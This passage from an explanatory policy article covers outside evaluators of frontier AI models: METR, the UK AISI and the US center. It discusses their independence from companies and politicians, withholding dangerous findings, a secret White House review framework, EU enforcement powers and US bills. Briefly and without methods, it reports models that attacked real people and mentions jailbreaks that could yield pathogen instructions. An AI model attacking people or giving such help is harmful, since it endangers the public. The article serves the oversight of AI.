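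Evaluators have remained critical of companies despite depending on them. METR disagreed with Anthropic in public, and the UK AISI identified the models that attacked real people. OpenAI covers only Transluce's computing and equipment costs for the pilot, and METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was also unpaid. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

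### Dependence on politicians

The other criticism is that politicians can silence an institute or redirect its work. A company can do little to a government body except refuse it access, but a government can replace the body's director, change its remit and stop its reports. Within three months, the US government replaced its center's director and apparently stopped the center's reports.

British ministers changed their institute's remit in 2025 to rule out work on bias, but they haven't publicly silenced the institute. Its legal position wouldn't prevent a later government from going further.

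Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that moving closer to President Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Some evidence supports the second view. Transformer reported that Fall was briefed on Mythos's capabilities, but that the center's own tests seem to have had little influence on the export controls. Staff who work for the president's advisers might have more. But the center could have gained that influence and kept publishing, and nobody has publicly explained why it had to choose between them.

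Private evaluators are less exposed to this kind of pressure. METR published its reports on Anthropic while the government's testers were publishing almost nothing about American models. But METR has no general access to classified information, so it can't replace the center on subjects such as nuclear weapons. The White House can also pressure the companies themselves, as it reportedly did when it asked developers to hold models back from Britain.

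### Reasons to keep findings private

Some findings are dangerous to publish. If testers discover a prompt that makes a model explain how to spread a pathogen, a full report would give readers the prompt. The Journal's sources linked the pause in publication to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

This argument is a better reason to cut the dangerous parts of a report than to publish nothing. The UK AISI's post on Mythos Preview described the model's hacking ability without revealing a method of attack, and the center could presumably do the same. The fears also don't explain a halt to reports on Chinese models, which criminals can already download and examine.

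*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix problems before publication among the principles OpenAI wants evaluators to follow. Security researchers have long given software companies a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak, which people could use at once, but less sense for a finding that a company's staff ignored warnings, because publishing that early would harm only the company's reputation.

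Confidentiality can also make companies more candid. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other internal data. It would have been very unlikely to do so if METR could publish everything, because rivals could then read it. A company is also more likely to admit that it doesn't understand a model's behaviour if the admission won't be in the news the next day. METR's report suggests that this arrangement can work. The public learned METR's conclusions and that much of the evidence had been left out, whereas it learned neither from the US center.

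### A framework for the firms in the room

The government has kept its testing rules private as well as its results. In August 2026 the White House presented its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models to a group of companies but didn't publish it. According to Nolan, the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, how capable a model must be to fall under it, or which "trusted partners" get early access. A source familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that reportedly decide which models qualify.

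Only a handful of companies were present, according to Nolan's source. Smaller developers and those that release open-weight models worry that the arrangement will favour large companies with closed models, though Nolan names none of the worried firms. If a bank is choosing between a closed model that the government has reviewed and a cheaper open one that it hasn't, the bank's lawyers will probably prefer the reviewed model, even if the review found problems. The smaller developer can't easily respond because it doesn't know whether it may submit its model or what standard the model would have to meet.

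Being left out of the framework also has advantages for a company that is trying to catch up. The company avoids a review of up to 30 days and the reported limits on its own employees' access to the model during that time. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether these advantages outweigh the harm.

Other critics object to the secrecy itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, wrote: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, feared that the administration was creating a licensing system in private.

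The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but publishing the rules on who can take part would be much less risky. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a company that gets no early access can find out why.

A developer that takes part might not learn its own results. Budd's letter notes that under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

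### What a law would change

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had compulsory powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if officials are investigating a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and can order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

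The Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office has no clear right to examine a model that a company is still developing. Officials must also protect trade secrets, so the Act gives regulators access without guaranteeing that the public will see what they find.

The United States has no such law. In July, Transformer described a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the center's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the center, but companies still wouldn't have to submit models. The Great American AI Act, then a draft, would require frontier developers to have a licensed outside auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

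By December, Congress had three stronger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

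The SAFE AI Act would give government staff a legal right to the kind of position that METR has at Anthropic by invitation. Such a law would largely address the criticism about dependence on companies, because they could no longer withdraw access.

It would do much less to reduce dependence on politicians. All three proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where the US center already sits. Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", but the center stopped publishing even though it is part of one. To protect the findings, Congress would also have to require the regulator to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, and any official who blocks a summary to explain why to Congress.

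Compulsion might also make companies less candid. When a regulator can block a product and others can sue over it, a company's lawyers will want to check every answer its engineers give, and engineers may stop writing down their doubts. Officials who can force a company to hand over a model still can't easily make its staff mention an odd result that no rule requires them to report. This effect is easy to exaggerate, because companies are also guarded when they cooperate voluntarily, as OpenAI's list of approved employees shows.

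In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules, while pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which can't punish them. A law on AI could similarly give a regulator the power to demand models and stop releases, and have a separate institute hear from engineers in confidence and publish what it learns without naming them.
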